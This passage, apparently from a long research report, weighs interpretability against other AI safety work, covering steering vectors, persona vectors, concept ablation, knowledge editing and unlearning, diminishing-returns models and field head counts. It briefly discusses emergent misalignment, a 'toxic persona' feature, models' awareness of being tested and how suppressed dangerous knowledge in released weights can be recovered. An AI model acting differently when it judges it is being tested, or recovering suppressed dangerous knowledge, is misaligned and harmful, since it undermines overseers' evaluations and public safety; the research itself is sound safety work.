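| B | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| C | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, −1) |

The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so w is (2, 0). With α = −1, a new answer with activations (3.5, 1) moves to (1.5, 1), much closer to the candid average of (1, 2).

This works because flattery shifts the activations in nearly the same direction on all three prompts. If the differences were (5, 3), (3, −3) and (−2, 0), their average would still be (2, 0), but subtracting w would push the model towards flattery on the third prompt.

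This problem also occurs in real models. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 36 multiple-choice datasets, steering worked better when the differences agreed in direction and the two groups were easy to separate along that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some prompts responded strongly and others moved the wrong way. Slightly rewording the prompt often made a vector work poorly. Strong steering also made the text worse, although moderate steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points.

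These methods can fail even on simple tasks. *Steering off Course* (2025) tests vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, without the five worked examples normally included in the prompt. With default settings, one kind of vector recovered the five-example performance in 20% of combinations of model and task. Searching for better settings raised this to 52%.

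Some steering vectors do work on datasets other than the ones they were made from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors that steer models to admit in their written reasoning that a hint influenced their answer. Vectors from every dataset in the study worked on a set of difficult science questions. The size of the effect depended much more on the dataset a vector was applied to than on the one it came from. A developer would therefore have to test a vector in each new setting, even if it worked well in the setting it came from.

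Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the most direct comparison of steering with ordinary alternatives. Potts, who defended interpretability against its sceptics, is one of the co-authors. They tested hundreds of concepts on two small Gemma models and asked each method to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer full of the right concept scores zero if it is gibberish. They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text:

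| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered the models far better than any direction did. The simple internal methods were slightly better at detection, though counting words worked almost as well.

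Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this treated sparse autoencoders unfairly, because the automatic labels on their features were poor. They matched features to labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score but stayed below prompting, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage". Some features therefore steer well, but the feature a developer needs for a particular concept may not be among the best matches.

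AxBench also suits prompting, because models are trained to follow instructions such as "mention baseball". Steering is more useful when instructions fail, as they did with the hiring models, or when a researcher wants to suppress something like Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. These uses are narrower than replacing prompts in general, but closer to what alignment researchers need.

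### Using directions during training

Steering a finished model means altering its activations every time it runs. Several projects from 2025 used directions during training instead, so that the finished model would not need steering.

Anthropic's persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process turns a description of a trait into difference-of-means vectors and keeps the one from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can use this vector to monitor an unwanted trait, suppress it after training, or add it during training.

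Suppose a model could fit a set of flattering training answers by shifting its activations 2 units towards sycophancy. If the developer adds a vector that supplies those 2 units during training, the model can fit the answers without building the shift into its weights (its internal settings). The shift then disappears when the developer removes the vector. In practice, the vector would match the required shift only partly.

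The same idea applies to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after this kind of training, and found a "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards the feature produced misaligned answers, and steering away from it reduced them. This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, because nobody had to guess beforehand that a persona was involved. But OpenAI also found that a little further training on harmless examples restored good behaviour, which a developer could do without knowing about the feature.

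Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in the same year, blocks the unwanted direction during training. If u is the direction with length 1, CAFT replaces each h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

so the model can't use u to fit the training data. The researchers reported far fewer misaligned answers after training on insecure code, without a loss on the coding task itself. They found directions both with sparse autoencoders and with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and then had to judge which ones represented something undesirable.

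Both methods should be compared with improving the training data. They are most attractive when a developer can't repair the data or doesn't know what is wrong with it. Blocking one direction may also lead the model to use another, as in the earlier example where training hid gender in a third activation. Researchers need to test both methods on ordinary training data, where the unwanted trait is less obvious than in deliberately insecure code.

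### Editing

Knowledge editing changes the weights, so its effects last. Researchers often picture a model's factual memory as a database, in which a pattern of activations for "Eiffel Tower" is a key that retrieves "Paris". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) locates much of this memory in the feedforward parts of the network, which process each word separately.

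Researchers locate a fact in a model with the same kind of swap that traced gender bias in GPT-2. In an example Nanda gave Wiblin, they ask the model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part carries the fact.

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, comes from David Bau's group and changes one such record. If W is the matrix of weights that turns keys into values, k is the key for the Eiffel Tower and v* is a value that makes later layers answer "Rome", a simplified version of the edit is

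W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v*. ROME's full formula also accounts for other common keys to disturb them less. The edit also affects the model's answers to related questions. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gives train directions to Rome.

Side effects arise because keys overlap. For any other key q, editing the value at key k shifts the output by (k·q)/(k·k) times the difference between the new value and the old. If k is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.8, 0.6), the Louvre's value shifts by 80% of the difference between the values for Paris and Rome.

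Nanda described a stranger failure in a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When told "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answers Rome. According to Nanda, the edit adds a new record so strong that it overrides the others without deleting them. The original fact can survive because the ROME editing method replaces one layer's output for one key. Other layers may hold the same fact, and a description of the tower that doesn't name it may produce a different key.

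If the old fact survives an edit, that is a minor problem for someone correcting an outdated capital city but a serious one for someone removing dangerous knowledge. Nanda thinks the field of "unlearning" should be called "knowledge suppression." If a company suppresses a model's knowledge of bioweapons and then releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can try to undo the suppression, which is much easier than teaching the model the subject again. The alternative is to leave the material out of training, but that requires knowing what to exclude before an expensive training run.

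Newer methods reduce some side effects. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, restricts the change to directions that leave a chosen set of other facts alone. In the example, this means replacing k in the edit with the part of it that doesn't overlap with the Louvre's key:

p = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

and the edit becomes W′ = W + (v* − Wk)pᵀ / (p·k). The Eiffel Tower still moves to Rome, and the Louvre now stays exactly where it was. But take a third landmark with the key (0.6, −0.8), which nobody thought to protect. The original edit would have shifted its value by 60% of the difference, and the new one shifts it by 167%. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so there is usually more room to avoid such collisions, but the guarantee still covers only the facts that someone chose to protect.

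PISCES, another 2025 method discussed by Barez and colleagues, breaks a model's weights down into features and removes those that correspond to an unwanted concept. Its developers reported less damage to neighbouring knowledge and more resistance to relearning than with earlier methods. However, greater resistance to relearning does not mean that the knowledge has been deleted, and the method depends on finding every feature that carries the concept.

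For ordinary corrections, the simplest baseline is to put the right fact in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to reverse, so editing the weights has to offer a further benefit, such as a correction that still works when nobody controls the prompt.

### Understanding or access?

The most common tool here is a direction computed from labelled examples. The linear probes, steering vectors and persona vectors all rely on one, and so did the method that reduced bias in the hiring models. This meets the test of breadth proposed earlier, since one method helps with several problems.

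However, a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model well. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than sparse autoencoder features. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so better classification doesn't directly lead to better steering, as Wu and colleagues observe.

Most of the practical gains have required access to a model's activations but little detailed understanding of them. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes partly with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between a standard probe and the best possible performance, without anyone explaining how Gemini represents a cyberattack. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, so nobody had to work out which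 layer mattered.

Even editing, which began with an account of where models store facts, depends on that account less than it seems to. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact with the method ROME's developers used is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit, and that editing other layers could work just as well.

Understanding has contributed more to diagnosis. OpenAI's toxic persona feature suggested why narrow training had broad effects, and the picture of memory as a database helps explain why an edited model would output Rome as Obama's birthplace. Both explanations are much less detailed than a circuit. Current methods are weak at removing dangerous knowledge from a model with public weights. Of all these tasks, this one probably requires the most detailed understanding, since an attacker can search for any copy that the developer missed.

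## Why might each added researcher achieve less?

The most familiar reason to expect diminishing returns is that people tend to solve the easiest problems first, so those who join a field later must work harder for each result. Interpretability researchers have already solved some of the easier ones. For example, several teams have found a direction for gender in a language model, but nobody has shown how to remove dangerous knowledge reliably from a model with public weights.

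Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 questions that would each take a year, and everyone independently picks one at random. If n people have already chosen, the chance that the next recruit picks a new question is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% with 10 people and 13% with 200. Real researchers talk to each other and read each other's papers, so the loss should be smaller. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team can check whether a result holds up.

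A growing field may run short of mentors and compute. If 20 experienced researchers can each supervise four trainees, the 81st trainee either goes without a mentor or takes time from the other 80. For compute, suppose that each researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the computing power they have. If n researchers share a fixed total C equally, their combined output is

n × √(C/n) = √(Cn)

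so four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. But a donor who pays for four times the compute as well gets four times the output. Money can't do much about a shortage of easy problems, whereas it can buy computers fairly quickly and train mentors over some years.

Finally, later recruits may be less suited to the work if the most suitable people joined first. This is doubtful for a young field, because many people who would be good at interpretability had never heard of it when the first teams were hiring.

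### The logarithmic model

A simple formula for diminishing returns is

V(n) = k ln n

where V is the total benefit from n researchers, ln is the natural logarithm and k sets the scale. The next researcher adds about k/n, so the hundredth adds a tenth as much as the tenth. Each doubling of the field adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200.

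The best-known argument for this formula in debates about research priorities is in Owen Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). A field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will need 10 researcher-years for the first batch, 100 for the next and 1,000 for the last. If the problems are equally valuable, each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

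The argument holds only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, benefit has little to do with difficulty, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Researchers don't need to know which problems are easy. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt imagined 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers dividing their effort equally among the unsolved ones. After 1,000 units of effort they had solved 58, and the marginal return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200 units, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic formula. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units the return fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the formula's 2, because the researchers were concentrating on the few problems left. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this departure from the formula was partly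 an artefact of fixing the number of problems, since real fields usually find new questions as they go.

A similar formula applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty, a case Cotton-Barratt (2014) examined in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose that learning to detect hidden goals reliably is equally likely to take 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is one third after 100 researcher-years and two thirds after 1,000.

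There is some evidence for the formula in other fields. If resources grow by a fixed percentage each year, logarithmic returns imply steady progress, and the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen at a roughly constant pace while research spending grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt admits that drug research may have become less productive for other reasons too. He also expects the formula to fail near the start and end of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so returns diminished much more slowly. Interpretability is young enough for this difference to matter, though it isn't clear how well such counts measure progress.

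### The economists' model

Economists usually separate the effect of crowding from the effect of what people already know. In a standard model,

rate of new ideas = νR^λ A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and ν is a constant. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the formula for sparse autoencoders.) The model goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had in effect set φ to 1, so that growth kept accelerating as the number of researchers rose. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this.

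The exponent λ measures crowding at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of new ideas, and if it is 0.5, the rate rises by only 41%. Jones (2004) explains in *Growth and Ideas* that duplicated work is one reason to expect λ to be below 1. The exponent φ measures whether old discoveries help new ones (positive φ) or hinder them (negative φ). Jones compares a negative φ to fishing in a pond, where each fish is harder to catch than the last.

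In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by each one's productivity, and found that productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. The density of computer chips kept doubling at the same pace, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the rate of improvement.

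But this is a decline over time, and it doesn't reveal how much one more researcher would add today. In the economists' model the next researcher adds λ times the current average, so a donor needs to know λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why it is hard to estimate. If β stands for 1 − φ, the model implies that in the long run

growth of knowledge = λ × growth of research effort / β

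Research effort grew by about 4% a year from 1930 to 2015. If knowledge grew by 1% a year, both λ = 1 with β = 4 and λ = 0.75 with β = 3 fit the data. With the first pair, research productivity fell only because ideas got harder to find, while with the second, crowding was part of the cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a version in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of research effort. In that version, old discoveries don't make new ones harder, and the whole decline in productivity comes from the number of researchers.

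Direct estimates of λ are mostly low but vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates ranging from about 0.1 to 0.56, many of them from equations that relate American patents to research spending. Sequeira and Neves pooled many such results in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020) because the results disagreed so much. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), their analysis points to fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, while a companion analysis points to only weak diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas.

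Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual interpretation of the decline. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen, but that firms' average growth had fallen after accounting for growth in patents. So whether research became less productive depends on whether one measures ideas or their effects. Interpretability researchers could likewise keep publishing as many papers per person while each paper did less to make AI systems safe, and a donor who judged the field by its number of papers wouldn't notice the decline.

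### A worked example: five problems against one

Suppose interpretability helps with five alignment problems and has 200 researchers. A rival area helps with one problem, equally important, and has 10. (These head counts are invented.) Assume also that each interpretability researcher's work helps with all five problems at once, and that the benefit for each problem follows the logarithmic model with the same k. The next researcher then adds

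- 5k/200 = 0.025k in interpretability
- k/10 = 0.1k in the rival area.

An added researcher would achieve four times as much in the rival area, even though interpretability is five times as broad. Returns would be equal if interpretability had 50 researchers, since 5k/n = k/10 when n = 50.

This calculation should count only the problems where interpretability improves on simpler methods. If that is true of two of the five, the break-even point drops from 50 researchers to 20. Each additional such problem raises the break-even point by 10.

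Newcomers should join the rival area until it has 40 researchers, when an added researcher would achieve as much in either area (k/40 = 5k/200). After that, they should divide between the two. Interpretability doesn't need to shrink to 50 people. Even if someone could reassign all 210 researchers from scratch, the best split would be 175 in interpretability and 35 in the rival area. Interpretability is five times as broad as the rival area, so it should be larger, but not 20 times as large.

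The answer changes if returns diminish more slowly. Suppose the benefit for each problem is kn^λ instead of k ln n, and that existing knowledge makes research equally easy in both areas. The next researcher now adds λkn^(λ−1) for each problem:

| Returns | Next researcher in interpretability, compared with the rival area | Size at which interpretability breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.25 times as much | 50 |
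| λ = 0.25 | 0.53 times | 85 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.1 times | 250 |
| λ = 0.75 | 2.4 times | 6,250 |
| λ = 0.9 | 3.7 times | about 98 million |
| λ = 1 | 5 times | never |

When λ is near 1, crowding hardly matters and the choice between areas depends on breadth. The better choice switches from the rival area to interpretability when λ rises above about 0.46. Most patent-based estimates are below that, while the square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields (λ = 0.5) slightly favours interpretability. Two people who agree on how broad interpretability is and how many researchers it has could therefore still reasonably disagree about where the next researcher should go, because they accept different estimates of λ.

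Existing knowledge can matter just as much. Suppose interpretability has 20 times as much of it as the rival area. Its fivefold advantage at λ = 1 then shrinks to 5 × 20^(−0.5), or about 1.1, if φ is −0.5, and grows to about 22 if φ is +0.5.

Head counts can also mislead, because Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total effort put into a field so far. A field that grew quickly has solved fewer of its easy problems than its current size suggests. Suppose interpretability's 200 researchers, most of them recent arrivals, have put in 600 researcher-years in total, while the 10 people in the rival area have each worked there for 12 years, for a total of 120. The next researcher-year is then worth 5k/600 in interpretability and k/120 in the rival area, which are equal.

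These figures all assume a typical recruit. Someone who would be more than four times as productive in interpretability as in the rival area should choose interpretability even under the logarithmic model.

### Why returns might not diminish

Researchers also make things that help each other, though the models so far mostly treat them as competitors for a limited supply of problems. Jones points out that a scientist can work on only one project at a time, whereas any number of people can use the same idea at once. Once someone has designed a computer chip, ten factories can use the design as easily as one. The same is true of datasets and software. For example, anyone who tests a new auditing tool on the AuditBench models doesn't have to train models with hidden behaviours first.

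Suppose a researcher builds a tool that makes everyone in the field 1% more productive. With 10 colleagues, this is worth a tenth of a researcher, but with 200 it is worth two. In the logarithmic model, the tool adds

k ln(1.01n) − k ln n = k ln 1.01 ≈ 0.01k

to each problem, however large n is. So the toolmaker adds about 0.05k in interpretability and 0.01k in the rival area, and the penalty for crowding has disappeared. That is still less than the 0.1k an ordinary researcher would add in the rival area. To match it, the tool would have to make all 200 interpretability researchers about 2% more productive. A widely used tool could easily do that, but many tools find few users beyond the people who built them.

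Existing tools are a weaker argument for hiring. They can raise what an added researcher achieves from one year to the next, but at any one time the 201st researcher may still add less than the 200th, since both have the same tools.

Over longer periods, the help researchers give each other can outweigh crowding. In Jones's model, when everything grows at a steady rate, the stock of knowledge is proportional to R^(λ/(1−φ)). If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.6, the exponent is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of new ideas by only 41% at first, but eventually gives the field 2.4 times as much knowledge as it would otherwise have had. So returns can diminish in any given year but increase in the long run. Someone who expects very powerful AI systems within a few years can't count on those long-run gains, and should give more weight to λ.

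Minimum team sizes are another reason to doubt the smooth curves. Suppose a project to examine a large commercial model needs eight people, some to do the engineering and others to interpret the results. The first seven achieve little without the eighth, who seems to add the whole value of the project. Returns therefore rise until the team is complete, which the logarithmic formula can't represent. The formula is least trustworthy for very small fields, so the figure of 0.1k for an area with 10 researchers may be too high.

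This doesn't necessarily favour interpretability. A field with 200 people can usually form a team of eight by moving people from other projects. The rival area may be the one with too few people, and then one recruit might achieve almost nothing there while five might achieve a great deal. A donor with money for five salaries should therefore compare what five people would achieve together in each area, instead of finding where one person would achieve the most and multiplying by five.

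Cotton-Barratt's argument explicitly excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose each researcher has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a discovery that would transform the field. An added researcher makes a difference only if none of the n existing researchers makes the discovery, so they raise the chance of success by 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.00099 in a field of 10 and 0.00082 in a field of 200, a fall of 17%. If interpretability has 200 researchers and the rival area has 10, and the discovery would help with five problems in interpretability but one in the rival area, the next researcher does about four times as much good in interpretability.

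How much rare successes matter depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. Suppose that every researcher has one idea and that people use only the best one. If values follow an exponential distribution, under which ideas many times better than average are extremely rare, the best of n ideas is worth on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times an ordinary idea. The next researcher adds 1/(n + 1), almost exactly as in the logarithmic model. Sornette and Zajdenweber (1998), in *Economic returns of research*, consider a Pareto law instead, under which a few huge successes can make up much of the total. If the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, the expected value of the best idea grows roughly with n^(2/3). In the worked example, a λ of two thirds would favour interpretability.

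Both calculations assume that researchers make independent attempts. If most of the 200 are trying variations on the same fashionable method, they will probably succeed or fail together, and one more person trying it adds little. The argument from breakthroughs is therefore a good reason to hire people with unusual ideas, but a much weaker one for enlarging the field's biggest teams. It is also hard to test, because no one can tell whether a field that hasn't had a breakthrough will eventually have one.

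### Other things that can diminish

People also use "diminishing returns" for claims that have little to do with the number of researchers. One concerns money for each person. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) relates researchers' annual funding K to their output Q, measured by papers and citations, with the formula

ln Q = ln α + β ln K

where β (a different quantity from the β above) shows whether returns to funding decrease. They do if it is below 1. If β were 0.5, doubling one researcher's grant would raise that person's output by 41%, while giving the same money to a second, equally good researcher would double the total. Diminishing returns to funding per person can therefore be a reason to hire more people.

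A separate claim is that the effort needed to explain models grows faster than their capabilities. Naseem lists a "combinatorial explosion" among the drawbacks of finding circuits by swapping activations, and notes that the number of paths through a deep network also explodes. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. If a path can go through one head in each layer or skip the layer, there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, possible paths. Doubling the network's depth squares that number. Researchers avoid checking every path by using faster but less precise approximations.

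If this claim is right, a fixed number of researchers will explain a shrinking share of each new model. But it doesn't imply that each added researcher achieves less than the one before. Suppose 10 researchers can explain 10 circuits a year in a small model but only one in a large model, and 20 researchers can explain 20 in the small model and two in the large one. Each circuit takes ten times as much work to explain in the large model, but doubling the researchers doubles the output in both. A donor might decide that circuits in large models are too expensive to be worth funding, but that would be because returns are low, not because they diminish.

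Successive edits to a single model can also achieve less and less. Karvonen and Marks's edit removed most of the bias in their hiring models, so a second edit for the same bias could remove only what was left. What a model has learned may also limit how much editing can improve it. Suppose a network has learned to predict the moves of ordinary chess players, and someone suppresses the parts responsible for its worst mistakes. It might then play like one of the better people in its training data, but suppressing more parts is very unlikely to make it play like the best chess programs, because it never learned how. These limits apply to a single network, so they would reduce what the next researcher can achieve only if that person kept editing the same model for the same fault.

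## How crowded is interpretability compared with other safety research?

Roughly one in five people at technical AI safety organisations works on interpretability, if a head count from September 2025 is about right. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 68 active organisations with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, and gives each organisation a single category. Adding up the rows for five of the categories gives these totals:

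| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share of the 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical safety research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do and tend to do) | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do) | 11 | 2% |

Assigning each organisation to a single category works badly for large companies. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although the company also does a lot of other safety research. Google DeepMind's 30 fall under mixed research, although they include Nanda's interpretability team, and OpenAI's 15 fall under language models. Interpretability's share would drop to 13% if nobody at Anthropic worked on it, and rise to 27% if everybody counted at the three companies did.

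The total of 620 is also doubtful. A university researcher commenting on the analysis said that many people do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, and its author agreed. The count probably misses some interpretability researchers for the same reason. Nanda told Wiblin in mid-2025 that mechanistic interpretability alone had grown to "a couple of hundred people", well above the 122 in the table.

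Companies also employ many people to train finished models to behave well. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical safety work, puts their number at over 500 "in some sense". Adding 500 to the 620 would cut interpretability's share to 11%, but they belong in the total only if making today's chatbots behave counts as safety research. Arb Research counts it because it defines the field as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. Its interpretability section is also broad, including lie detectors and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

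All these numbers are small compared with the AI industry. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Interpretability may be crowded compared with AI control, but it is still tiny next to the work of making models more powerful.

### Papers

Published research has grown much faster than these head counts might suggest. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data set on the field's history up to mid-2026, counts preprints on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, and separately counts safety preprints of all kinds:

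| Year | Interpretability preprints | All safety preprints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The two counts come from separate searches, so the ratios are rough. The number of interpretability papers rose more than ninefold in four years, but their ratio to all safety papers ended slightly lower than it began. By this measure, interpretability doesn't seem to have been taking over safety research, and it grew because the whole field grew. The ninefold rise is more relevant to concerns about duplicated work, since two teams can duplicate each other's experiments however many people work on something else.

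The measured size of the field depends heavily on the search terms. An earlier version of the interpretability search included the word "interpretability" alone and picked up papers from nearly all of machine learning, so the data set's compiler dropped the word. Academics have worked for decades on explaining the predictions of statistical models, often for doctors or lenders and without AI catastrophe in mind. Including that work makes the field several times as large.

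A broad definition of safety research can make the total much larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Safety* counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, roughly ten times as many per year as the data set behind the table found between 2021 and 2024.

Interpretability looks more dominant at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 by their titles and abstracts, and about 28% of those it classed as AI safety were on interpretability. This figure excludes academic explainability, which had its own class. Only nine papers were on AI control and 34 on scheming and deception. However, these counts miss a lot of safety research because many researchers publish it only as reports or blog posts.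 Newer areas are probably undercounted the most.

### Money

Interpretability looks neglected in grant records. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemises $763.6 million in AI safety grants, of which $1.04 million went to interpretability and about $96.7 million to evaluations. It concludes that interpretability attracts far more scientific attention than one would expect from its funding.

However, these grants are a poor measure of interpretability's funding because they exclude what companies spend on their own researchers. If the 40 people counted at Anthropic all worked on interpretability and each cost the company $300,000 a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend $12 million a year on them, more than ten times all the itemised grants. Investors have also put money into interpretability, including $50 million into Goodfire, a company that specialises in it. The largest category of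 grants, field-building ($326.1 million), includes fellowships, and some of the fellows will have chosen interpretability.

The figure for evaluations also needs care because about two thirds of it is government money for institutes in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which the data set assigns to evaluations. A donor who wants to know how scarce money is in each area would learn more by asking how many good projects recently failed to find funding, which totals of past grants don't show.

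### Newcomers

The strongest evidence of crowding concerns people at the start of their careers, and much of it is from 2023. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, an advanced training course in AI safety, were about interpretability in June 2023. All the students at three bootcamps where he taught started out interested in interpretability. At Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions, interpretability events drew 3.12 times as many participants as events on other topics.

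These figures exaggerate how many people build a career in the field. Interpretability offers plenty of projects that a student can finish in a week or two. If 88% of course projects were on interpretability in 2023 and about 20% of professional staff worked on it in 2025, many of those students must have gone elsewhere or failed to get into the field. Segerie was less sure that senior researchers were over-represented in interpretability. He noted that Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from it while new teams were forming at other organisations.

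However, he organised two competitions on spurious correlations, the misleading cues that a model can pick up from its training data, and none of the participants used interpretability, although he strongly encouraged them to. He admits that this is weak evidence, but people who enjoy studying interpretability evidently don't always use it to solve other problems.

More recent figures from training programmes are less specific to interpretability. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, or around 18 for each place. MATS's *Winter 2026* lists seven tracks, including empirical research, theory and biosecurity, but none for interpretability. MATS's *Summer 2026* mentions interpretability among the subjects of individual mentors' streams, alongside control, evaluations and governance. Nanda said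 in 2025 that he took about eight fellows every six months. If he still did so in summer 2026, he would have supervised about 7% of the cohort.

Segerie wrote that interpretability streams were among the most competitive at MATS in 2023, and that people tried hard to get in, were turned down and lost motivation. This crowding reflects a shortage of mentors more than a shortage of problems. When 18 people compete for a place, one more applicant mostly displaces another, so persuading one more student to apply adds little, while adding someone who can supervise eight students might be very valuable, even in the same field.

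### What Ngo and Nanda think

Ngo defended interpretability against Segerie but agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. He relied on Segerie's numbers for this, so his agreement shouldn't count as an independent observation. His position does show that someone can think a field is the most promising one available and still want fewer beginners to enter it.

Nanda's view is better informed, since he has supervised many of those beginners, and it goes against his interests as leader of an interpretability team. He told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability is likely to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety research. He mentioned AI control as a newer area with less teaching material, along with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. He also worried that few people seemed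 excited about directly making AI safe, for example by finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

But he wanted more talented people in every area of safety, including interpretability, and thought that a much larger share of AI researchers should work on it. He also didn't think that joining the field had become much less valuable than a few years earlier. He had grown more pessimistic about ambitious projects and more optimistic about modest ones, and there were now many more clearly useful things to do. He uses "oversubscribed" to mean that interpretability gets too large a share of the available people, which could be true even if the next recruit would do a great deal of good. Neither he nor Ngo ranked research areas, and a careful survey of many researchers would be better evidence than two people's impressions.

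### Why people choose it

Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "a bit of a nerd snipe", a puzzle so appealing that technically minded people find it hard to leave alone. He finds the problems beautiful and likes getting results quickly. Researchers can subtract a suspected gender direction, for example, and see within minutes whether a model's answers change. Someone who designs rules for supervising future AI systems may wait years to learn whether the rules work.

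The field is also easy to enter. Most projects don't require training a language model, and once someone has used a lot of compute to train a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, others can reuse it many times with little compute. A student can do useful work on a small, freely available model. In Nanda's experience, newcomers need to be fluent in linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and know the basics of probability and a few other subjects, but they don't need a degree in advanced mathematics.

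Good teaching material then attracts students, some of whom go on to write more of it. Nanda says interpretability has better educational resources than several other areas, and suggests he is partly responsible. Segerie used interpretability in his classes because it was engaging, and by 2023 he had enough material for ten hours of teaching.

These reasons have only a little to do with how much the work reduces the risk from AI. Some of them, such as cheap experiments and quick feedback, should still help by making each researcher more productive.

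### Searching under the streetlight

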